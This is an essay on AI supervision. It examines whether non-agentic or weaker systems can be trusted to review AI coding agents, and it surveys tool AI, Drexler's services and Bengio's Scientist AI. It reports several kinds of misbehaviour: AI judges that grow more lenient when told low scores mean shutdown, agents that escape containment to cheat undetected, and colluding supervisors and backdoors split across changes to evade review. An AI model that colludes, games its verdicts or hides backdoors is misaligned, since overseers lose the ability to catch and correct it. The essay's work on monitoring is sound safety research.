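# Non-agentic and less capable AI systems as trusted supervisors of other AI systems

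## The problem of who supervises the supervisor, and the proposed answer

AI supervision is the use of AI systems to check the work of other AI systems. Developers have come to rely on it because AI agents now produce far more than people can read. But the supervisor is also an AI system, often trained in much the same way as the one it checks, and its operators may have no more reason to trust it. One proposed answer is to use a supervisor that has no goals of its own, or one that is too weak to deceive anybody, and to keep its job narrow enough that it can still do it well. If this works, at least one of the systems would not be a possible adversary.

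### A codebase that an AI writes

Software companies keep their code in a shared repository. To alter it, a programmer submits a change (a "pull request"), which merges into the code everyone uses once a colleague has read and approved it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that its merged changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). The programmer Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, uses the company's chart to put the January figure at around 1,000 on a weekday.

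Claude writes about 90% of the code in the repository for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how changes to that code are checked. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reads the change without the history of the session that produced it. After the change is submitted, several agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on whether each finding is real, and a separate review looks for security holes. An open finding from either review blocks the merge. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, then rates the risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, including the author.

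A simplified version of this case helps test arguments about supervision. An AI agent proposes 30,000 changes a day to a company's code. A second AI system reads every change and approves it, blocks it or passes it to a person. Together, the company's engineers have time to read about 300 changes a day.

The second system is a supervisor, which judges another AI system's work and can approve, block or report it. A monitor is a supervisor that reads an agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, during the work or afterwards. A guardrail is a supervisor that checks a system's outputs before they reach the outside world and blocks those it judges too harmful.

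The first system is an agent, meaning that it chooses its outputs for their effects, usually over many steps. It writes code, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again until the change goes through. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a law article, contrasts "copilots", which produce content when a user asks for it, with "autopilots", which act on their own to reach a goal.

A supervisor has to catch mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government. In the code-review case, a mistake might be a rounding error in the billing code. An unauthorised action might be a script that reads a password file the agent was not permitted to open. An unsanctioned strategy might be deleting the tests that keep failing. The worst case is a backdoor, a hidden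 way into the software, that the agent has deliberately disguised as routine maintenance.

The supervisor's miss rate is the share of bad changes it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless changes it flags. Both matter because the engineers' time is fixed. If the supervisor flags just 1% of harmless changes, it sends the engineers about 300 a day, which is all they can read.

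### Why people cannot do the checking alone

Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that human review used to keep pace with writing because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Agents now write code faster than a senior engineer can read it. If each change takes ten minutes to read, 30,000 changes take 5,000 hours, which is an eight-hour day for 625 people.

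Few companies have anything like that volume, and at most of them people still read the code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. It is less clear how thorough those reviews are, since 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review and benefits if human reviewers appear overwhelmed, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

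Experimental evidence also exists, though it too comes from a company with a product to sell. Claude Code long asked users for permission before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop looking at what they are approving. Users approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That number proves little on its own, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But Anthropic also compared human testers with an automated classifier on dangerous commands. According to the software site Hyrax, the testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

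According to the same account, however, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code puts to them. People seem to read when the decisions are few and look important, and stop reading when they are many and look alike. That suggests saving human attention for the few cases that deserve it, which is the purpose of the classifier in Anthropic's pipeline. But then something other than a person has to choose those cases. In the code-review example, if the supervisor approves a backdoor instead of passing it on, no engineer sees it.

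### Why a capable supervisor restarts the problem

The best model available is the obvious choice of supervisor, and developers use roughly that. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says it is "typical to use one frontier AI agent to monitor another", where "frontier" means among the most capable in existence. The monitoring agent reads the other agent's actions and its written reasoning about them.

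The company wanted a supervisor because it could not establish that the coding agent would always behave as intended, and because the agent was capable enough to make a bad change look like a good one. Both reasons apply to a supervisor that is just as capable and goal-directed. Such a supervisor could approve a change it ought to block and write a convincing defense of it. To rule this out, the company needs something to supervise the supervisor, and if it picks another model of the same sort, that model needs a supervisor too. The regress stops only at a supervisor that people have reason to trust without another one checking it.

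A rough calculation shows that an extra layer of supervision may reduce the risk of undetected deception very little. Suppose the company estimates a 5% chance that its coding model is deceptive, meaning that it hides its aims or actions from its supervisors in order to pursue those aims. If the supervisor is a second copy of the same model, the chance that both are deceptive is still about 5%, because they had the same training. If the supervisor were a different model with its own, independent 5% chance of being deceptive, the figure would fall to 0.25%. Models from different developers presumably lie somewhere in between, since they learn from overlapping data by similar methods. The fresh context in Anthropic's pipeline keeps the reviewer from inheriting the author's assumptions about a particular change, but it does little to reduce this shared risk because it doesn't change the reviewer's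 training.

The second layer is still useful because it will catch many honest mistakes. Two deceptive models may also have different goals, so a deceptive supervisor might still report the coding agent. The layer fails completely against deception only if the supervisor deliberately lets the agent's bad changes through. This would be collusion, which means AI systems cooperating to hide or permit something against their operators' intent. A company that uses one frontier agent to supervise another is relying on the supervisor to be honest, or at least not to collude.

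Investigators have already run into the regress in practice. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, investigated the Hugging Face incident of 2026, a hack involving a swarm of AI agents. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and some 1.2 million file fragments from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. METR's small team gave most of the reading to AI models and spent roughly $400,000 on it. Its investigators warned that they were "not robust to the possibility that these agents were deceptive in their analysis". They also noticed that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often took on the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This second problem can occur without deception, and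 it would also make a model a worse code reviewer.

Monitoring may not get easier with time. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's December account, tracked the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving agent. Many of these properties are weakening in new models, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Trust and competence

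A supervisor can fail by working against its operators or by not noticing problems. Trust concerns the first failure and competence the second, and a supervisor can have either without the other.

Here, a trusted system is one that people have judged, on stated evidence, not to work against its operators in a given task. An untrusted system is one that nobody has shown to be safe from deliberate deception. A new frontier model is therefore untrusted when its training ends, even if it would never deceive its operators. A trusted system may still be a poor supervisor. A linter, a simple program that flags sloppy formatting and common slips in code, is among the most trusted kinds of software, but it will miss almost any backdoor. The people in Anthropic's experiment did not want to let dangerous commands run, but they missed 86% of them. A frontier model reading the same material might notice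 nearly everything and deliberately leave some of it out of its report.

Researchers who design tests for monitors treat whether a monitor can detect bad behaviour and whether it can be trusted as separate questions. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six claims about monitoring that a developer should have to support with evidence. One is that the monitors would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and another is that the monitors are trusted. The proposal matters more because developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. Hall and Thompson also separate whether a model can tell bad behaviour from good from whether it will faithfully audit another model from the same company. So far they have worked mainly on the first question.

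Competence is much easier to measure than trustworthiness. A researcher can plant a hundred bugs and count how many the supervisor finds, but a deceptive supervisor could find all hundred and still deliberately approve a harmful change. Ordinary performance figures have the same limitation. Wang reports that between June and September 2026 the number of merged changes to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that engineers had to revert fell by over 40%. This is decent evidence that the reviewing agents catch ordinary mistakes, but very weak evidence about deception, because engineers revert a change only when somebody notices a problem. These statistics would count an undetected backdoor as a successful change.

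Product warnings also tend to cover only failures of competence. In November 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Ship, a service whose agents review, fix and approve code changes. Kobie (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* that the company cautions that the service may "miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". That warning is useful to customers, but it doesn't address whether the agents might notice a problem and ignore it.

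### The argument in five premises

The proposed answer to the regress needs both properties from the same supervisor, without a further supervisor to vouch for it. Set out in full, it has five premises:

1. Some AI systems have no goals that deception would serve.
2. Other AI systems are too weak to deceive successfully, whatever goals they may have.
3. Operators can make supervision narrow enough for such systems to do it well.
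4. Several supervisors will not all fail on the same cases.
5. The supervisors will not cooperate with the systems they watch.

Premises 1 and 2 are alternative grounds for trust, so refuting one does not refute the other. Under premise 1, the company would use a non-agentic system, which answers, classifies or checks without selecting its outputs for their effects on the world. If asked whether a change sends customer data outside the company, the system would reach its answer without regard to what the engineers will do next. The answer may well be wrong, but the system would have no reason to deceive them. Under premise 2, the company would use an older or smaller model, which might have aims of its own but could not deceive the company without revealing that it was doing so.

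Premise 3 is about competence, and the argument needs it whichever ground for trust the company picks. It is in tension with premise 2, because the weaker the supervisor is, the safer it is to assume that it cannot deceive, but the more it will probably miss. If the coding agent builds its backdoor out of four changes on four different days, each harmless by itself, a weak supervisor might honestly report that all four are fine. Asking a narrower question, such as whether a change opens a new network connection, is meant to solve this problem, since the supervisor would not need to understand the whole codebase to answer it. Premise 1 does not have this tension with premise 3, since a system could in principle know a great deal and still pursue nothing. However, it is uncertain whether anyone can build such a system and whether it would stay that way in use.

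Asking narrow questions tends to require several supervisors. One looks for new network connections, another for edits to the tests, and a third compares the change with the agent's description of it. The company's safety then depends on how the supervisors fail together, which premises 4 and 5 address. Premise 4 is false if the supervisors have correlated errors, meaning that they make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would produce. This can happen without any intent, for example when three models learn from the same flawed examples. Premise 5 is false if there is collusion, which does require something like intent. More varied supervisors would help with shared blind spots, but they would not guarantee against collusion between systems that can find a common interest.

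The argument can be useful even if its premises do not hold perfectly. The company's realistic alternative is the arrangement AISI describes, in which one frontier agent watches another, but the company could use both kinds of supervisor. It could keep the frontier supervisor because it is better at spotting problems, run a trusted one beside it, and let either block a change. The trusted supervisor would be worth adding if it caught even some of what the frontier one might let through on purpose, provided its false alarms did not use up the 300 changes a day that the engineers can read.

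## What it means for a supervisor not to be an agent

A company that wants a supervisor without goals has to be able to tell which systems lack them. The word "agent" doesn't help much, since people use it for anything from a scheduled script to a model that works on a codebase for days. It is more useful to split agency into features that the company can check one at a time, then ask which of them could give a supervisor a reason to deceive its operators.

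### Four features of agency

These features matter most for supervision:

- Training that rewards outcomes. Developers adjust the system according to what its outputs brought about, such as a passing test or a satisfied user, instead of comparing each output with a fixed correct answer.
- Planning over many steps. The system picks its current output partly because of what it will do later.
- Memory between tasks. Something from Monday's work can affect Tuesday's.
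- Power to act. The outputs change something directly, without a person carrying them out.

A system can have any one of these properties without the rest. A chess program plans many moves ahead but can discard the game as soon as it ends. A customer database keeps lasting records but doesn't plan, and a fuse can cut the power to a whole house without having been trained. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists similar properties (persistence, autonomy, goals and an open environment) and notes that older software already had each one on its own. Agency also comes in degrees, according to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025). In that scheme, a system's model of outcomes may cover only which things tend to occur together, or also the effects of intervening, or, beyond that, what would have happened otherwise.

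A supervisor is most likely to acquire a reason to deceive from training that rewards outcomes. Suppose the company rewards its code reviewer whenever an approved change stays in the codebase for a month. Engineers don't revert flaws they never notice, so the reviewer would earn the same reward for approving good code as for approving bad code and describing it so reassuringly that nobody checks. Suppose instead that the company asks experts to label 10,000 old changes as safe or harmful, then trains the reviewer to match the labels. The training then discourages misleading answers because they are wrong answers, at least where the experts labeled the change correctly.

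Planning, memory and power to act mostly determine what a system could do with a reason to mislead people. A reviewer that sees each change once and remembers nothing would have trouble getting a four-part backdoor through on four different days. But planning can also contribute to the reason itself, because a system can be given a goal in its instructions and see that misleading people would help achieve it. If an operator tells a capable planner to keep complaints from engineers to a minimum, the planner has a reason to mislead them, however it was trained.

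### Testing whether consequences change the verdict

A company that buys its supervisor may not know how the developer trained it. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a definition that doesn't require this knowledge: an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75. It gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it heads right, and 0.30 if it heads left. If the experimenter swaps the odds and the mouse has the chance to learn this, it starts heading left. The mouse is an agent because it adapts in this way. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is also "optimal"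 for stopping the water, but it isn't an agent, because it won't move if somebody widens the pipe.

The equivalent experiment for a supervisor keeps the code change the same and varies the consequences of the verdict. A non-agentic supervisor should give the same verdict whether blocking the change has no further effect or permanently shuts down the coding agent.

One awkward result of the definition is that a thermostat is not an agent, but the thermostat together with its designers is. The thermostat would not adapt if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, but the designers would have built it differently. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) as an agent, but generally not the finished system, which can no longer adapt. They argue that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them,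 so anyone looking for goal-directed behaviour often has to include that process. A company therefore cannot make a supervisor non-agentic just by freezing it after training, since the coding agent may also be frozen while it works and could still write a backdoor.

### Six supervisors, from easy to hard

The table applies the four features to six systems that could check another system's work.

| Supervisor | Training rewards outcomes | Plans over many steps | Memory between tasks | Power to act |
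|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | No training at all | No | No | Accepts or rejects a proof |
| Spam filter | Only faintly | No | Some, if it learns from users' reports | Moves messages |
| Small classifier trained on harmful text | No | No | No | Blocks text, if operators connect it |
| Model trained only to predict text | No | Only by imitating people who plan | No | None |
| Chat model prompted to act as judge | Yes | Yes, in its reasoning | Usually none | Gives a verdict |
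| Monitor that investigates with tools | Yes | Yes | Often | Runs commands and opens files |

A proof checker confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Its verdict doesn't depend on what the verdict might lead to. This makes it about as non-agentic as software gets, but it is also very limited, because it can judge code only when somebody has stated mathematically what the code should do.

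The spam filter is slightly less clear-cut. Its developers train it on messages that people have marked as spam or not, so it learns mainly from labels. But many filters keep learning from users' reports, and users mostly report the messages that reach their inbox, so what the filter learns next depends slightly on the outcomes of its past decisions. The filter still can't plan, and it has no model of the user. As with the thermostat, the team that maintains it does most of the adapting.

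Learning what harm looks like does not give the classifier an interest in causing it, because training only measures whether its score matches the label. This is true even if the training data includes thousands of descriptions of attacks and the classifier learns a detailed statistical picture of dangerous text. The realistic problems are with its competence. It will probably miss kinds of harm that the labels didn't cover, and if a chat model wrote the labels, the classifier may copy that model's mistakes. Companies also use the word "classifier" for a chat model instructed to answer yes or no, which is a very different system.

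The text predictor is the first hard case. Its developers train it to guess the next word of existing documents, and the training doesn't depend on what effects its words have. But people with goals wrote those documents. The essayist Gwern Branwen writes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that he thought the worry about planning inside such systems was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a text predictor from 2020, could imitate agents. If the company asks a predictor to complete the sentence "The reviewer concluded that this change was", it will get something a reviewer might have written, and some reviewers are careless or dishonest. So a predictor can produce deceptive text even though it has no reason of its own to deceive.

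Developers first train a chat model to predict text, then train it further by rewarding, for example, replies that people rate highly and code that passes its tests. A company that wants a judge usually takes this finished model and gives it an instruction such as "You are a strict code reviewer", which changes the model's task but not its training.

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, ran something close to the mouse experiment on three such judges: Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. The judges rated 1,520 fixed responses, most of them as safe or unsafe. In one condition, the prompt did not mention consequences. In each of the other three, the researchers added one sentence telling the judge that low scores would get the evaluated model retrained, that low scores would get it permanently shut down, or that high scores would get it released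 to millions of users. The verdicts should have stayed the same, but some changed, and in 58 of 72 comparisons they became more lenient or stayed level. In the largest shift, the share of subtly harmful responses that the DeepSeek-R1 judge flagged fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. That model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a keyword search of 4,560 of these texts found no mention of the consequences.

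The judges were probably not protecting the other models. The drop from 33.1% to 23.3% came when the prompt promised release to millions of users, which should have made a judge that cared about consequences stricter. Gupta and colleagues suspect a trained tendency to avoid conflict. The experiment had no condition with an irrelevant extra sentence, so a longer prompt may account for part of the shift. The models are also about two years old. But the result counts against treating a chat judge as a neutral instrument, because what the judges had learned elsewhere, presumably in training to be agreeable, affected verdicts that should have depended only on the text.

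The monitor with tools has every feature in the table. To check a suspicious change, it might run the code in an isolated copy of the system, search the repository for related edits and leave notes for its next session. Because it chooses commands for what they will reveal, it is an agent by definition. AISI's description of one frontier agent monitoring another refers to this case.

It is more debatable whether the chat judge is an agent. It answers one question and stops, much like the classifier, but the company could quickly turn the same model into a coding agent by giving it tools and a different instruction. Any goals or habits that training produced would be present in both jobs. The judge and the investigating monitor are therefore best understood as agents in a supervisor's role. This doesn't make them hostile, but the role is not evidence that they are safe. The role does affect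 their opportunity to cause harm, since a judge with no memory and no tools can do much less with a bad motive than a monitor that has both.

### Tools and oracles

The idea that an AI might be safe if it only gives answers is much older than chat models. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the Singularity Institute, which worked on making superhuman AI safe, had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Another user reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

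The main example is Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best one, leaving the user free to ignore it. It has no incentive to trick anybody, because no quantity in its workings goes up when the user obeys. Karnofsky describes both agents and tools as two-step programs. Each first calculates which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person. Programmers can nearly always separate the two steps, so they can nearly always choose the summary. If more data would help, the tool can report what to collect and why, and people can gradually allow the requests that prove harmless.

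An "oracle" may still be an agent. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom define an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and they find that even this is difficult to control. Karnofsky complained that they took the oracle to be an agent locked in a box, with goals that its answers might serve. On that reading, the definition restricts only the power to act and leaves the other three features open. Bostrom later listed ways such a system could go wrong. In Gwern's summary, it might manipulate users into asking easier questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. Both failures require a system that benefits from being right, which a proof checker does not.

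Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), partly by pointing out that most software doesn't wait for approval. Computers reallocate memory without asking the user, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. His more important objection was that the reasoning behind a superhuman plan may be too long for anyone to follow, so the system has to select an explanation. To follow an instruction like "describe the consequences to the user", a program needs a measure of a good description, and the obvious measures depend on what the user ends up believing. The system is then optimising a person's beliefs. If the measure were how well things turn out instead of how accurately the user understands them, a false description could score best.

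This is a serious problem for a planner, and a smaller one for a supervisor with a narrow question. A supervisor could do either of two calculations:

- Estimate P(harm | the change merges), the probability that the change does damage if it goes in, and report the number.
- Choose the verdict v that maximises E(value | the supervisor announces v), the expected result of saying it.

A supervisor that chooses its verdict based on how the engineers will react might call a harmless change dangerous because the scare would make the team more careful. A supervisor that only estimates the danger ignores those reactions, since its estimate depends only on the code and what the code would do. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) draws much the same distinction for advice in general: optimising for results favours manipulating the client, but optimising for results given an action does not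 have to.

Karnofsky's argument is weaker for a chat model than for Google Maps, because a programmer wrote the code that displays Google Maps' results and can inspect it, while a chat model has no separate code for summarising. The model learned how to explain things in training, partly from rewards for explanations that people liked. Taking away its tools removes its power to act but doesn't undo that training, which is more likely than the tools to give it a reason to mislead.

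### General intelligence as a set of services

Eric Drexler, then writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, focuses on what a system's task requires rather than what the system is. He argues that highly capable AI could take the form of many services, each with a bounded job, and that an all-purpose agent would add little of value.

The standard example is translation. A perfect translator would need to know a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry, but it has the narrow task of turning one text into another and then stopping. The usual argument for why AI could be dangerous is that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. Drexler replies that this holds only for goals that concern the future. A system that only has to translate the current sentence gains nothing from still existing next week, and training would tend to eliminate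 planning for next week because it wastes computation.

If this is right, it is very good news for supervision, because a competent code reviewer also has to know a lot. Reviewing a single change resembles translating a sentence in the relevant ways: it has an input, an output and an end. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler's restatement from 2025, includes overseeing plans among the jobs for specialised systems. It also favours applying a fixed model to one problem after another, so that each decision ignores the ones before it. (By then he used "oracle" to mean a non-agentic question-answering system, which is nearly the opposite of how Karnofsky had read the term.)

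A system that performs a bounded task isn't necessarily bounded itself. Drexler's evidence came from Google's translation systems of the 2010s, which engineers trained only to translate. Today a company can get a translation, or a code review, from a general chat model that learned to pursue goals in other tasks. Drexler's argument supports training a reviewer from scratch just for reviewing, but it gives much weaker support for treating a coding agent as a service when it is assigned to review. Drexler also leaves open how many tasks resemble translation. Reviewing a single code change probably does, but investigating whether an agent has been building a backdoor over several months seems much less similar.

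### Whether supervisors will become agents too

Even if non-agentic supervisors are possible, companies might not use them. Gwern argues that agents will beat tools on two counts.

The economic argument begins with Amdahl's law, under which the slowest step limits how much a process can speed up. If a person's approval takes half the total time, making everything else instantaneous can only double the speed. The faster the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the person. Customers also tend to want results rather than advice; for example, people open a map application to get somewhere.

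The argument about intelligence is that a system learns more if it can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run and how long to think. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after it played against itself. A tool that has seen only routine cases may also fail badly outside them. And an agent can always decline to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool on any task.

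*Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool asked for the best plan may well recommend putting itself in charge, because the tool is its owner's most capable resource. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, adds that models tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone wants this.

The economic argument applies only partly to a supervisor, since a supervisor's product is a verdict. Amdahl's law does create pressure to give the supervisor the power to decide without waiting for an engineer, but a classifier can hold that power as well as an agent can. The classifier would probably be faster, because an investigation with tools takes longer than computing a single score. A supervisor that has to answer one question about one change also has no plan to propose, so it has no opportunity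 to recommend itself.

The claim about learning is stronger. Anyone who suspects a backdoor wants to run the code, follow the strange function call and look at last week's edits. A monitor that can do this should catch more than a classifier that sees only the text of the change. But Gwern's idea of agency is very broad. It includes attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input, and a small classifier can use attention without having any goal about what its verdict leads to. A fixed script could also provide some of the benefit of investigating without an agent. It could run every change in isolation, record its network connections and pass the record to a classifier, but it would test only the suspicions that the company thought of in advance.

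An agent can always imitate a tool, so it could perform as well as one. But a company worried about deception cannot assume that its supervisor will choose to behave like a tool.

Practice so far favours Gwern's prediction, since Anthropic's code reviewers and the monitors that AISI describes are all agents. But the competitive argument is strongest when a company has to pick a single supervisor, and a classifier takes little enough compute to run alongside an agent. Whether judging takes less ability than doing is a separate question, and for code the answer seems to vary a lot with the kind of flaw.

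### The power to block

A supervisor that can stop a change affects what happens next, even if it is only a classifier. One could argue that this makes it an actor, so a "non-agentic guardrail" is a contradiction in terms.

Kenton and colleagues give a good reason to reject this by separating incidental from directed influence. A system directs its influence at an outcome only if it would act differently if its actions affected that outcome differently. A fuse has a large effect on a house, but it would melt at the same current whatever the consequences for the people inside. Likewise, a classifier that blocks every change scoring above 0.8 has power but doesn't use it to pursue a goal.

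Incidental influence can still do damage. Gwern points out that Google Maps, a standard example of a harmless tool, has changed traffic patterns because so many drivers follow it, and critics have accused it of making traffic worse in some areas. A code guardrail could have a similar effect. The coding agent tries again whenever the guardrail blocks a change, so over thousands of attempts the changes that get through will tend to be the ones the guardrail is bad at judging. This can happen without the guardrail deceiving anyone, and a person who reads only the approved changes might not notice.

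The more worrying case is a guardrail whose influence becomes directed after the company installs it. Suppose the company retrains its classifier every month and counts a block as correct if no engineer overturned it. This seemingly routine practice rewards blocks that engineers accept, including wrong ones they were too busy to question. The classifier still does no planning, but the retraining process now adapts to how people respond to its verdicts. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the classifier and that process together start to look like an agent. The company could avoid most of this by having experts label a random sample of all changes, blocked and approved alike, without seeing what the classifier decided. But the experts can do only 300 readings a day, so labeling the sample would leave fewer readings for suspicious changes.

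## Scientist AI: a predictor built to have no goals

Scientist AI is the most developed proposal for a non-agentic supervisor. A company that retrains its guardrail on the blocks its engineers accepted gradually trains it to produce blocks that look acceptable, and Scientist AI's training is designed to exclude all feedback of this kind. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and colleagues proposed it in early 2025, a few months before he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the formal argument that it would be safe.

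They trace deception in current models to "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. They blame both stages of a chat model's training, because imitating human writing can pass on human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding the model when evaluators like its answers favours answers that influence the evaluators. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes how serious the misbehaviour had become by September 2026, with agents escaping their containment to cheat on tasks while trying to avoid detection.

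A Scientist AI would only estimate probabilities. If an engineer asked whether a code change contains a backdoor, it would return a number such as 0.03. LawZero describes agency as resting on the power to act, goals and intelligence, and the design restricts the first two but does not limit intelligence. The proposal therefore relies on premise 1 but not on premise 2. It requires a guardrail at least as capable as the AI it guards, because that AI could otherwise easily get around it.

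### Recording who said what

An ordinary language model trained on the sentence "This change only tidies the formatting" learns to produce sentences like it. Scientist AI's dataset would instead hold a record such as "On 3 March the change's author wrote that it only tidies the formatting", which is true even if the author was lying. Bengio and colleagues call this a communication act. They reserve plain factual statements for direct measurements, the outputs of programs that somebody has run, and statements with a proof. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The dataset would record that the website stated this in 2025, without presenting the claim as fact.

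The truth of the claim then becomes a hidden variable, which the system never observes directly and has to infer. Whenever a source asserts X, training must include "X is true" among the possible explanations for the assertion, along with others, such as that the source was mistaken or had a reason to lie. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to play a central part in the best explanations because one fact can account for many records. If a compound is toxic, that explains lab measurements, warning labels and articles in a dozen languages, which would otherwise each need a separate explanation. After training, an operator could ask whether X is true, instead of what people would say about X, and sometimes get a different answer.

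Much of this is still a specification. The paper describes what the conversion of raw text must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. It is also unclear how well the factual form would work for questions whose answers almost never appear directly in the data, such as whether a programmer meant harm. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption to test, for example by checking that the predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases and translations. They also do not want to start from an existing language model, because it has already trained on unconverted text. Training from scratch would make a faithful version expensive, although they think fine-tuning an existing model could provide some early evidence.

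### Estimating a Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian posterior is the probability of a claim after taking the evidence into account. Suppose 90% of code changes are routine. Authors describe a change as routine 95% of the time when it is, and 30% of the time when it isn't. The probability that a change is routine, given that its author says so, is then

(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.97.

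Now suppose the change also opens a new network connection, as 1% of routine changes and 30% of other changes do. If the two pieces of evidence are otherwise independent, the probability that the change is routine falls to about 0.49. The author's statement still counts as evidence, but the system never has to treat it as a fact.

Scientist AI would do this for every claim it can express in words, mathematics or code. It starts with a prior, a set of initial weights over possible causal models of the world that gives more weight to models with shorter descriptions. It then raises the weight of models that explain the dataset well and lowers the weight of the rest. To answer a question, it averages the models' predictions by weight. If two equally weighted models put the chance of harm at 40% and at zero, the answer is 20%. Ordinary training might settle on either model, and if it settled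 on the second, the supervisor would confidently report no risk.

No computer could carry out this calculation in full, so a neural network (the "predictor") approximates it. Training penalises probabilities that are inconsistent with each other or with the data. For example, if the network gives 0.9 to a change opening a connection, and 0.9 to the connection being harmful if it exists, it has to give 0.81 to both together. The penalty, or loss, reaches zero only when every answer equals the posterior. At that optimum, the data and the prior determine each answer, so the predictor can't choose one for its effects. Bengio and colleagues call such answers "honest", though they can still be wrong.

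For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes sets of intermediate statements, such as "the new function contacts an outside server" and "the company owns that server". The predictor estimates how likely these statements are to be true, and the system averages over several sets. This should improve accuracy, much as a proof sketch makes people more confident in a theorem. It also gives engineers some reasoning to inspect.

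### Training that ignores consequences

In consequence-invariant training, developers may not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of using its answers. The rule also covers choosing among saved versions of the model, so a developer that released ten versions and kept the one with the happiest customers would break it, even if each version had trained on a fixed dataset. Companies normally develop products this way, so one under commercial pressure might find the rule hard to follow.

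The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Events after deployment can also enter the dataset for a later training run as ordinary records, but training must not use them to favour predictors that caused good outcomes.

An accurate predictor can still steer events, as a toy example in the paper by Bengio and colleagues shows. A counter starts at zero and moves one step left or right each turn. It moves right with whatever probability the predictor announces, as long as that probability is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every announcement in that range is correct. The predictor could therefore push the counter towards 10 by announcing 3/4 whenever the counter is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above.

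The formal definition of consequence-invariance deals with this by relabelling the future. For the counter, swapping left and right gives a mirror image that is equivalent to the original under the prior. Let b(z) be the predicted probability of moving right from position z, minus 1/2. An invariant predictor must have b(−z) = −b(z). The predictor that steers towards 10 fails because it pushes right at both −5 and 5. But a predictor that steers towards zero passes, since zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

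They require only that the training process treat mirror-image predictors alike, not that a half-trained predictor be perfectly symmetric. This mathematical condition would be difficult to verify from the model's behaviour. How exactly it relates to the plain rule against consequence-based signals remains an open question.

### The guardrail rule

The predictor sits inside ordinary software (the "scaffold") that decides what to release. The scaffold asks the predictor for the probability of a specified harm H if it releases an output, and again if it withholds it. It converts both to log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and subtracts:

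excess = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold).

A negative result counts as zero. If the excess is at or above a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the output.

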